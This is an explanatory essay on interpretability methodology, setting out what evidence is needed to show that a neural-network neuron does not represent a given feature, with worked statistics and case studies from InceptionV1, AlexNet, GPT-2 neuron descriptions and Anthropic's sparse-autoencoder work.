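# How to Show That a Neuron Does Not Represent a Given Feature

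## What it means to say that a neuron is not a feature

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from numbers in earlier layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, and nobody decides beforehand what any one neuron should respond to. Researchers who study trained networks nonetheless often report that a single neuron "is" a detector of something, such as dog heads in an image network or Arabic script in a language model. These reports matter to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, because larger explanations rest on them. For example, if an explanation of how a network recognises beagles relies on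 a "dog-head neuron", it fails if that neuron does not represent dog heads.

Claiming that a neuron does not represent a given feature requires its own evidence. How much evidence depends on what people mean when they call the neuron a detector for that feature, and they usually mean several things at once.

### Neurons, activations and features

Take a neuron with three inputs, each of them the output of an earlier neuron: one that responds to snouts, one to eyes and one to wheels. Suppose the connection strengths, or weights, are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and that the neuron also adds a constant of −2.0 every time. On a photograph of a dog's face the three inputs might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted sum is then

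2.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.1 − 2.0 = 0.9.

This number is the pre-activation. It then passes through a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, here 0.9, and the neuron fires because this is above zero. With an equally clear snout but no eyes and no wheels, the sum is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and the neuron does not fire, so it looks like a head detector that needs both snout and eyes. But an unusually sharp snout, with an input of 1.4 and still no eyes, gives 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8, nearly as much as the whole face did. Two people could agree on every number and still describe the neuron differently, because someone studying ordinary portraits would call it a head detector and someone studying close-ups might well call it a snout detector.

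A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "contains a curve" or "is in Arabic script". But researchers also use the word for objects inside a model, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several, including single neurons, entries in a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to a distinction that philosophers already draw between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that has the causal effects) and its content (the external condition that the state stands for). A neuron is a candidate vehicle for a content such as "dog head". An experiment could support the claim "this neuron is not that feature" only if "feature" means the content.

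Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 tutorial by Olah and colleagues, shows a neuron that fires for two types of animal face and for car bodies. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

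### Neuron 4b:409

In a 2020 set of slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, asked how anyone could know what a single neuron detects. His example was unit 409 of layer 4b in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had published in 2014. Such a network computes the same neuron at every position in the picture, each time from a limited patch called the neuron's receptive field. The photographs that made 4b:409 fire showed dog heads.

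Olah raised two rival readings. The neuron might be a snout detector with a large receptive field, in which case the patches that excite it would show whole heads merely because the patch is bigger than the snout. Or it might respond to a special texture of fur that grows only on heads. Ordinary photographs hardly help to choose, since heads, snouts and head fur turn up together. The readings differ over pictures that are rare or that someone has to make:

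| Input | If it detects dog heads | If it detects snouts | If it detects head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog's face | fires | fires | fires |
| Nose and mouth alone | silent or weak | fires | silent |
| Head with the snout covered | weak | silent | fires |
| Patch of head fur with no face | silent | silent | fires |

Olah turned to feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* recommends the method because it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. In one of the tutorial's examples, the photographs that activate a neuron most suggest that it detects baseballs, but the optimised image suggests stripes. In another, it is unclear whether the neuron detects animal faces or snouts. The optimised image for 4b:409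 contained a snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement. Olah took this to confirm that the neuron responds to the combination, "something more like a dog head".

The optimised image for 4b:409 is good evidence that more than the snout contributes to the neuron's activation, and it counts against a mere texture, which has no arrangement. But "confirm" is a bit strong for the head reading, because a bare snout might also make the neuron fire. In the toy neuron with weights of 2.0 for snouts and 1.5 for eyes, a sharp snout alone is enough, yet a program that increased the neuron's activation would draw a face with both features because each adds to the sum. *Zoom In*, an essay from the same research programme, describes a dog head that the network assembles from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. This observation about connections between neurons is separate support for the head reading.

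Olah noted that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims of this kind, so disagreement was unsurprising. He listed sceptical papers alongside those that reported meaningful neurons. By his count, his group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

### The parts of a detector claim

Anyone who calls 4b:409 a dog-head detector is claiming at least four things: it fires when a dog head is present, it stays quiet otherwise, the head itself causes the firing, and later layers use the result. Neuroscientists divide claims about brain cells in much the same way. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes evidence that a response is sensitive to a feature, that it is specific to the feature, and that it is functional, meaning that it makes the information available to other processes. Its example is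 the fusiform face area, a region of the human visual cortex that responds to faces.

Researchers who studied ten curve-detecting neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 used slightly different criteria. These were causality (curves make the neuron fire, not something correlated with curves), generality (it fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures), purity (it has no meaningful second function) and family (the ten neurons together cover all orientations). None of these, including causality, concerns how the neuron's firing affects the output, so a neuron could meet all four criteria and still have no effect on it.

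**Sensitivity** is the share of inputs with the feature on which the neuron fires. To show that a neuron often fails to fire for dog heads, one would need a representative collection of dog heads on most of which it stays silent. An average can hide a failure of generality. A neuron that fires for every head facing left and for no head facing right has a sensitivity of about one half, but "dog head" is the wrong name for what it responds to. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) discusses generality as invariance. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to the orientation of a bar only at a particular place in the visual field, whereas the infero-temporal cortex represents what an object is regardless of its position. A test of generality should therefore sort the inputs by kind before counting how often the neuron fires.

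**Specificity** is the share of inputs without the feature on which the neuron does not fire. Its complement is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs contain a dog head, and that a neuron fires on 180 of them and on 490 of the other 9,800. Sensitivity is 90 per cent and specificity is 95 per cent, but only 180 of the 670 photographs that make the neuron fire contain a dog head. This share, 27 per cent, is the neuron's precision, and it is low because dog heads are rare. Showing that a neuron lacks specificity requires inputs without the feature that make it fire. These inputs are more informative if they have something in common, since 490 pictures of car bodies suggest that the neuron is polysemantic, while 490 unrelated pictures with weak activations may be noise.

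**Response to the feature itself** can fail even when both of those rates are perfect. If every snout in the photographs sits on a head and every head has its snout in view, a pure snout detector gets a perfect score as a head detector. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* describes a similar case. How uncertain an observer is about the orientation of a bar depends on the contrast of the image, so a brain cell that tracks the uncertainty will also track contrast. For the cell to represent uncertainty and not just contrast, its response has to follow the uncertainty when the contrast stays fixed. Showing that a neuron does not represent a feature therefore requires inputs in which the feature and its companion vary separately, which more photographs of the usual kind will not provide. The claim holds if the neuron's response to those inputs follows the companion instead of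 the feature.

**Use by the rest of the network** is the remaining part, and it has a literature of its own.

### Information that is present and information that is used

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Harding, proposes three criteria for testing claims about representation. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property (Information), if the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and if the pattern could in principle represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, so failing one of them counts seriously against the claim that a neuron represents a property but does not rule it out by definition.

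*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the gap between Information and Use with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a neuron's activation could perfectly indicate whether a picture contains a dog head even if all the neuron's outgoing weights were zero. Removing that neuron would not change the network's answer. No number of recorded activations can distinguish it from a neuron with the same activations that the classifier does depend on.

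An intervention can distinguish them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states Use as a prediction that removing the information from the activations should reduce performance on the relevant task. The simplest version is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or another fixed value. Olah reported that removing a different detector, one for right-facing animal heads and necks, caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result is evidence only about that detector and does not carry over to 4b:409.

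Denying Use would take the opposite result, in which intervening on the neuron leaves the output unchanged. Such a result comes with two cautions. The first is that use is relative to a task. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a rat in a maze, for which the texture of the walls is irrelevant until it looks for a place to climb out. Similarly, a neuron that makes no difference when the network names dog breeds might still matter when it has to tell a dog from a wolf. The second caution comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). A measured effect of zero can mean that the unit's influence is weak, or that the unit was already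 inactive on the tested inputs, so there was nothing to remove. The audit therefore reports every causal result with the fraction of inputs on which the unit fired.

Why not settle for Information and leave Use aside? Because a denial of Information is almost never available. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information as mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

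where R is the internal state, z the feature and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is zero only if the two are completely independent. The neuron with a precision of 27 per cent removes about 46 per cent of the uncertainty over whether a photograph contains a dog head, despite all its false alarms. Even a neuron for blue sky carries a little information about dog heads if photographs with a lot of sky contain fewer of them. As Yetman points out, almost everything correlates with everything else in some way, so a definition that stops at information makes almost everything a representation of almost everything.

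Baker and colleagues call this loosest notion Level 1. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and at Level 3 it must make a difference downstream. On their account, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents, at Level 1, an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of visual texture, all at once. By the same reasoning, 4b:409 represents heads, snouts and head fur at Level 1, so Olah's question has no single answer at that level and is a real question only under a stricter notion. Two researchers who disagree about whether a neuron represents dog heads may agree on all the data and differ over the level.

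Use alone does not determine what something represents either. Yetman observes that a street map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printer's. The map represents the streets because people finding their way rely on its relation to the streets, not to the ink. So showing that ablating a neuron changes something is not enough to support or refute the claim that the neuron detects a given feature; the change has to concern that feature.

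### When a false alarm is an error

If neuron 4b:409 fires strongly for foxes, a critic can cite this as proof that it is not a dog-head detector. A defender can reply that it is one and that its response to foxes is an error. The recorded activations don't settle the disagreement, and they are also consistent with a third view, that the neuron is a perfect detector of dogs-or-foxes.

Under Harding's Misrepresentation criterion, a representation is incorrect when, in the normal course of things, it leads later parts of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This can be tested in the fox case because InceptionV1 has output categories for several kinds of fox. If the neuron's firing on a fox pushes the network towards a dog breed, the firing works as a dog signal and the response to the fox is an error. If it pushes the network towards the fox categories, the neuron's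 role was never specific to dogs, and the critic is right. A defender who calls the firing merely an error is therefore predicting that it pushes the output towards a dog breed. Without such a prediction, no false alarm could refute the defender's claim.

### How strong the denial is

Each of the four parts can be read strictly or loosely. "Fires for all dog heads and for nothing else" is a universal claim in both directions, so it is refuted if the neuron stays silent for one dog head or fires for one car. Few researchers would defend that claim about any neuron, so refuting it shows little. "Mostly tracks dog heads" is a claim about rates, which a single counterexample can't refute. Denying it requires a fair sample and a stated threshold, such as a precision below one half.

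The claim that a neuron never responds to dog heads is also universal, but here the critic makes it, and no finite sample can prove it. If a neuron stays silent on n independently drawn pictures of dog heads, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any firing rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05, or up to roughly 3/n. Silence on 300 pictures is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent, and it is even weaker evidence about kinds of dog head that the sample left out. Showing that the neuron cannot fire on dog heads requires an argument from the network's architecture or weights.

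In practice, a long run of silence can still be enough to show that a neuron does not represent a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* argues that if a dictionary unit never activates across hundreds of samples containing a feature, no causal claim that the unit represents the feature can stand, however closely their directions match. This does not always hold for ordinary neurons. A neuron that fires on everything except dog heads carries a lot of information about dog heads, and later layers could use its silence as the signal. Silence on dog heads therefore refutes the claim that a neuron fires for them, but not the claim that it represents them, unless the neuron is also quiet on most other inputs.

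There is another reason why failure to find information is weaker evidence than it seems. Baker and colleagues note that an attempt to decode a property from recordings tests together whether the information is there and whether it has the format the decoder expects. If the attempt fails, the information may still be there in another format.

### Not this neuron, and not any neuron

"This neuron is not feature X" and "feature X is not any single neuron" are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence. To show that neuron 4b:409 is not a dog-head detector, we test that neuron. If it detects snouts instead, some other neuron may still detect dog heads. To show that no single neuron detects dog heads, we have to rule out every neuron in the network, since one good detector would refute the claim.

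Neither claim implies that the network lacks the feature. Each of the ten curve neurons responds most strongly to its own range of orientations, so none detects curves in general, but together they cover the full circle. In superposition, the way neurons jointly represent a feature can be much less orderly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria of Information, Use and Misrepresentation to networks in which the vehicle is a pattern across many neurons and appears only after the activations are rotated. A feature that no single neuron represents can meet all three criteria.

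*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first put online in 2024, tested whether the features learned by a sparse autoencoder were just single neurons. The autoencoder had about a million dictionary features. For a random subset of these, the researchers computed the correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the subset, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also checked by hand what the best-matching neurons responded to, for a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between each neuron and its feature.

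The search was broad enough to make a dedicated neuron very unlikely for most of these features. But a low correlation does not rule out a neuron that fires whenever the feature is present. Suppose a feature is present in 1 per cent of the text, and a neuron fires every time it is present and also on 10 per cent of the remaining text. If we count both as either on or off, their correlation is 0.29, so this case would still fall among the 82 per cent. The neuron is not a detector of the feature, since more than nine in ten of its firings occur when the feature is absent, but it may well be one of the neurons through which the network carries the feature.

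## Tests on recorded activations

The easiest way to test the claim that a neuron detects a feature is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the neuron's activation on each, and compare the activations with labels for the feature. This doesn't require altering the network or constructing special pictures. Recorded activations can show that the neuron fails to fire when the feature is present or fires when it is absent. They can't show whether later layers use the neuron, and they can distinguish the feature from others that usually appear with it only if the collection contains inputs with one but not the other.

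### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most claims that a neuron detects a feature start from the inputs on which it fires most strongly, often the top 20 out of millions. Suppose a neuron fires on 50,000 text fragments and its top 20 are all about chess. The other 49,980 could be about anything. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a very small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning in their top examples but have several at lower activations. They therefore divided each neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. A blinded annotator rated how interpretable the samples were, both for neurons and for the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about what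 it represented.

Top examples can also hide a feature that the neuron responds to. If a neuron's activation reaches 10 on Korean text and is 6 on every piece of Arabic text, the top 20 examples from a collection with plenty of Korean will include no Arabic, even though the neuron activates on all Arabic text. A critic who concludes from the top 20 that the neuron doesn't respond to Arabic is making the same mistake as a defender who calls it a Korean detector.

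Weak firings deserve less weight than strong ones. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so a false positive with an activation of 10 matters far more than one with an activation of 0.1. A critic should report both the number of counterexamples and how strongly the neuron fires on them.

Looking at more photographs has overturned some readings. Neuron 4a:406 of InceptionV1 looked like a curve detector until dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans. These photographs suggest that the name is too broad, but they don't contradict the curve reading on their own, because the rim of a cup is itself a curve. Refuting that reading would require showing that the neuron doesn't respond to most curves unrelated to cups or pans, such as bends in a road or the edge of a banana.

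### Counting hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory replaces the impression from a gallery of examples with four counts. Choose a threshold, and say that the neuron fires when its activation is above it. Every labelled input then falls into one cell of this table:

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Neuron silent | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

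The rates from the previous section follow directly:

sensitivity h = TP / (TP + FN)

false-alarm rate f = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If π is the share of all inputs that contain the feature, precision is also

hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

This last formula explains many of the arguments over supposed detectors. Suppose a neuron fires on 80 per cent of the inputs with the feature and on only 1 per cent of the others, and the feature occurs in 0.1 per cent of inputs. Among a million inputs, 1,000 have the feature, and the neuron fires on 800 of them and on 9,990 of the remaining 999,000. Its precision is 800 / 10,790, or about 7 per cent. To raise precision to one half without losing any hits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Low precision may therefore reflect the rarity of the feature more than any fault in the neuron, so a critic who reports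 low precision should also report π.

All three rates depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces both false alarms and hits. Someone defending the claim that a neuron detects the feature may choose the most favorable threshold, so a fair refutation has to consider all of them. One way is to compute the informedness, h − f, at every threshold and keep the maximum, which is 1 for a perfect detector and near 0 for a neuron unrelated to the feature. Another is to compute the AUROC, the probability that a random input with the feature produces a higher activation than a random input without it.

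Finding no counterexample leaves some uncertainty. If a neuron never fires on n independent inputs without the feature, the 95 per cent upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, by the same calculation as for a neuron that stays silent on n dog heads. In the example above, a precision of at least one half requires a false-alarm rate below 0.08 per cent, so establishing it takes about 3,750 inputs without the feature, with no firing on any of them. The critic's task is harder when the feature is rare, because the 300 silent inputs that bound the firing rate at 1 per cent must all contain the feature, and random sampling would have to go through 300,000 inputs to find them.

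### Object detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied these measures to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Zhou and colleagues had reported many object detectors in 2015, and Bowers and colleagues had found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks but not in networks trained on one item at a time. Each group had its own measure of selectivity, so nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the networks or about the measures. Gale and colleagues computed the competing measures on the same 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly.

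Zhou's criterion looks at the 60 images that activate a unit most and asks what share of them show the same kind of object. Above 75 per cent, the unit counts as an object detector. Morcos and colleagues had used a different index in 2018, the class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS:

(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A),

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation on images of class A and μ_¬A its mean on all other images. Both measures made some units look almost perfect. Of the 2,239 units from layer fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9.

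Unit fc6.1199, which looked like a detector of monarch butterflies, shows how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of monarchs among the top 60 images | 98 per cent |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarchs that reach the top 60 | 5 per cent |
| Share of monarchs with an activation of exactly zero | 5.8 per cent |

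Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, 59 show monarchs, but the collection's 1,241 monarchs are spread over the unit's entire activation range. A stricter measure is the percentage of images in a class that activate a unit more than every image from outside the class. No unit in the network completely separated a class from the others, and the highest score was 8 per cent, again for monarchs.

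The CCMAS can also be misleading because it compares means. A unit that activates on only one image gets a perfect score for that image's class. Unit fc7.31 had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to the class for which it got that score. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99 per cent for the unit with the best maximum informedness, 0.91. They mean that over 99 per cent of the images above the threshold were not monarchs, which is a precision below 1 per cent. The false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense, the share of non-monarch images above the threshold, can't exceed 9 per cent, because informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate and the hit rate is at most 1. The collection holds 580 other images for every monarch, so even a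 9 per cent false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than hits. The two reported figures don't quite agree, since nearly 2 per cent of the images above the threshold would still be monarchs at that rate. In a collection with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same unit at the same threshold would have a precision above 90 per cent. The reported figure therefore refutes the claim that this unit's firing usually means a monarch in ImageNet, but it does not show that the unit is bad at telling monarchs from other things.

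The low hit rates at high precision are stronger evidence, because the rarity of monarchs can't explain why so many of them activate the unit less than some image of another class does.

Newer networks did no better. Gale and colleagues tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. This method gives a unit a concept's label if the places in pictures where the unit fires overlap by more than 4 per cent with the places where human annotators marked the concept. One of the two VGG-16 units with the highest overlap fired on 99 per cent of the buses but also on 49 per cent of everything else. For every unit tested, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly contained no bus.

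Whether hidden layers contain object detectors depends on how selective a detector has to be, which Gale and colleagues concede is "a terminological point". One could reserve the word for units that classify without error, or accept any unit for which some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. An even lower standard may be defensible, but they think a hit rate of 8 per cent at perfect precision is too low under any reasonable use of the word. A defender can reply that "detector" never meant a perfect classifier, and that a hidden unit is one of thousands that contribute to the final answer. This reply defends the claim that the unit provides evidence for monarchs, but not the claim that the network recognises monarchs by means of that unit.

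The labels also limit what the test can show. ImageNet labels monarchs, but not orange wings with black veins. A unit that detected the wing pattern perfectly would therefore fail as a monarch detector whenever a monarch's wings were closed or another insect had similar wings. Gale and colleagues suppose that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere. Their test shows that the unit is not a monarch detector, but it does not rule out that the unit detects another feature.

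### Descriptions written by a language model

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score a description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlated the predictions with the real activations. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6 per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

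They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each. If the neuron didn't fire on one of these sentences, that counted as a miss. For the second, they searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fit the description. If it didn't, the firing counted as a false alarm. They checked the generated sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest.

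On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and 50 per cent of the passages that made them fire fitted the descriptions. In the terms defined above, these figures are the neurons' sensitivity and precision. The paper calls them "precision" and "recall" respectively, because it treats the description as a predictor of the neuron's firing. A neuron for "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colour words did not fire on magenta.

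Such descriptions could get high scores because the score was based on only ten text samples, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score drops only if one of the five random samples contains "2001". If one sample in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. Across the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision), so a high score did not help identify the accurate descriptions within this group.

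Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They swapped the values of whole groups of neurons in this way on tasks about numbers, verbs, places and times. The groups with the highest-scoring GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as random groups, except on the number tasks. Groups chosen by the correlation between activation and the relevant words changed it much more often. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the required way.

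A carefully chosen statistic of the recorded activations therefore predicted causal effects better than GPT-4's verbal summary did. The single-neuron result is evidence that the neuron isn't where the model keeps the year, but it is only weak evidence about whether the neuron helps to represent the year. A neuron passes the test only if it can turn 2024 into 2001 by itself, so one that carries a fiftieth of the information about the year would fail.

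Many of the descriptions are also too vague to refute. One is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", and Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Over 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain "related to". Before testing such a description, a critic has to decide which inputs it covers, and its defender may disagree.

### Close negatives and margins of error

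Random negative examples are usually too easy a test of a label. Suppose a neuron labelled "sport" fires only on text about tennis serves. It stays silent on sentences about tax law, as the label predicts, so the label passes. A sentence about a football match exposes the error, because the label predicts that the neuron will fire, and it does not. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for such negatives among sentences similar to the positive ones. They report that these close negatives falsify automatic explanations more effectively than earlier practice, and that the explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. They studied dictionary features, but the same reasoning applies to neurons.

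Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, address a related error. Researchers often pick out a "reasoning" feature because it is more active on text with reasoning than on text without. If certain cue words regularly accompany reasoning, this comparison may select a feature that responds to the words. The paper's test partly relies on a language model to guide the search for counterexamples. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a concept for an image neuron, then tests whether that concept strongly activates the neuron. Its concepts did so about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. This improves sensitivity, but a highly sensitive label can still be far too narrow to cover everything that makes the neuron fire.

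Better examples do not remove sampling error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured rate may lie from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of inputs that enter the rate. For precision, m is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires. For sensitivity, it is the number of inputs that contain the feature, and here rare features cause trouble. Take 50,000 images, a neuron that fires on 5 per cent of them and a feature that occurs in 0.1 per cent. Precision then rests on 2,500 images and has a margin of about 3 percentage points at the 95 per cent level. Sensitivity rests on 50 images and has a margin of about 19 points. If the neuron fires on 20 of the 50, a critic might want to say that it misses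 most instances of the feature, but the bound allows a true sensitivity of up to 59 per cent. The formula is cautious, and an exact binomial interval runs from roughly 26 to 55 per cent, which still includes one half.

The margin grows when someone tries many labels and keeps the best, because δ must be divided by C for the bound to hold for all C candidate labels at once. With 1,000 candidates, the margin for sensitivity in the example rises from 19 to 33 points. In simulations with a feature frequency of 0.1 per cent, Yan and colleagues found that estimates of sensitivity and AUROC had much larger errors than estimates of precision. Accuracy (the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree) had the smallest error, but it is nearly useless for rare features, because a neuron that never fires agrees with the label 99.9 per cent of the time. A small estimation error doesn't show that a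 metric can tell a right label from a wrong one, so researchers check that separately on units whose function they know.

Yan and colleagues also measure whether a label would survive a different sample. They draw a new dataset at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on it. They do this 100 times. The most frequent labels, enough of them to cover 95 of the 100 runs, form a set. Under certain assumptions, the true label lies in this set with at least a calculable probability. The guarantee assumes that the true label was among those the method could choose from, and that it beats every other label by a fixed margin, which nobody knows in practice. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If "dog head" is missing from the set, that is a reason to doubt that the neuron is a dog-head detector, but it does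 not establish a 95 per cent probability that the doubt is right.

### Anthropic's Arabic script feature

Bricken and colleagues set out to show that no single neuron in a model represents Arabic script, and theirs remains the most detailed argument of this kind from recorded activations. They studied a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dictionary features on the neurons' activations. Each dictionary feature has 512 coefficients, one per neuron.

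One of these dictionary features, A/1/3450, fires on Arabic script. A computer can easily recognise the script from its character codes, so the researchers could score every token (a short piece of text that a language model reads). Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent at activations above 5. The feature is less sensitive than it is specific. It fails to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", for example, where another dictionary feature fires instead. Over 40 million tokens, its correlation with the script score was 0.74.

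To check whether the autoencoder had merely rediscovered a neuron that already represented Arabic script, the researchers first looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly. They found one. Of its 20 examples, 18 were in English, one was in Arabic and one was in Cyrillic. By itself, this is weak evidence that no neuron represents Arabic script, since a neuron can respond to every piece of Arabic text and still respond more strongly to something more common.

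If the feature were a single neuron, one of its coefficients would be close to 1 and the others close to 0, but 27 neurons had coefficients of at least 0.1 in size. One neuron could still dominate, because the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so 26 of them could equal 0.1 and leave room for a 27th of 0.86. But the three coefficients largest in size were all negative. The neurons that contribute most to the feature are therefore less active when it is present, whereas a neuron that detects Arabic should be more active.

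The many contributions could still cancel out so that the feature follows a single neuron. The researchers therefore computed the correlation between the feature and every neuron over about 40 million tokens. (In rare cases in earlier experiments, this search had found a similar-looking neuron that the coefficients had missed.) The best match was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the tokens that activate it. Many Russian and Korean tokens also rank near the top of its logit weights, which measure how much a neuron directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the feature would be "effectively invisible" to anyone who studied only the neurons.

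The correlation search is the most important test because it covers all 512 neurons. It is very unlikely to have missed a good Arabic neuron, even though the dictionary feature is an imperfect detector. A neuron that followed the script score exactly would have had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature, well above that of neuron 489. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and the same kind of search among its dictionary features found a match with a correlation of 0.91, which shows that the method does find a counterpart when there is one.

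Neuron 489 may still help represent Arabic, even though it is not an Arabic detector. As Bricken and colleagues note, this would fit superposition well. A text is rarely in two languages at once, so a network can use the same neurons for several languages with little risk of confusion.

Three other features from the same study gave similar results. For Hebrew, the best match was again neuron 489, with a correlation of just 0.1, and no neuron had Hebrew among its top examples. For DNA sequences, the best match fired overwhelmingly on other things. For base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, the best neuron had a correlation of 0.18. It also responded to program code, HTML labels and web addresses, so it plausibly contributes to representing base64 but is a poor detector of it. The researchers chose all four features because they are easy to define by computer, so the cases prove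 that some features have no neuron of their own, but not how common such features are.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examined a broader sample of features from a much larger model and found that, for 82 per cent of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. But 0.3 is arguably a high correlation. If a feature and a neuron were unrelated, their correlation over n independent tokens would typically be around 1/√n, and the largest among N unrelated neurons would be near √(2 ln N / n). For 100,000 tokens and, say, 240,000 neurons, that largest correlation would be about 0.016, and a best match of 0.3 is almost twenty times as large.

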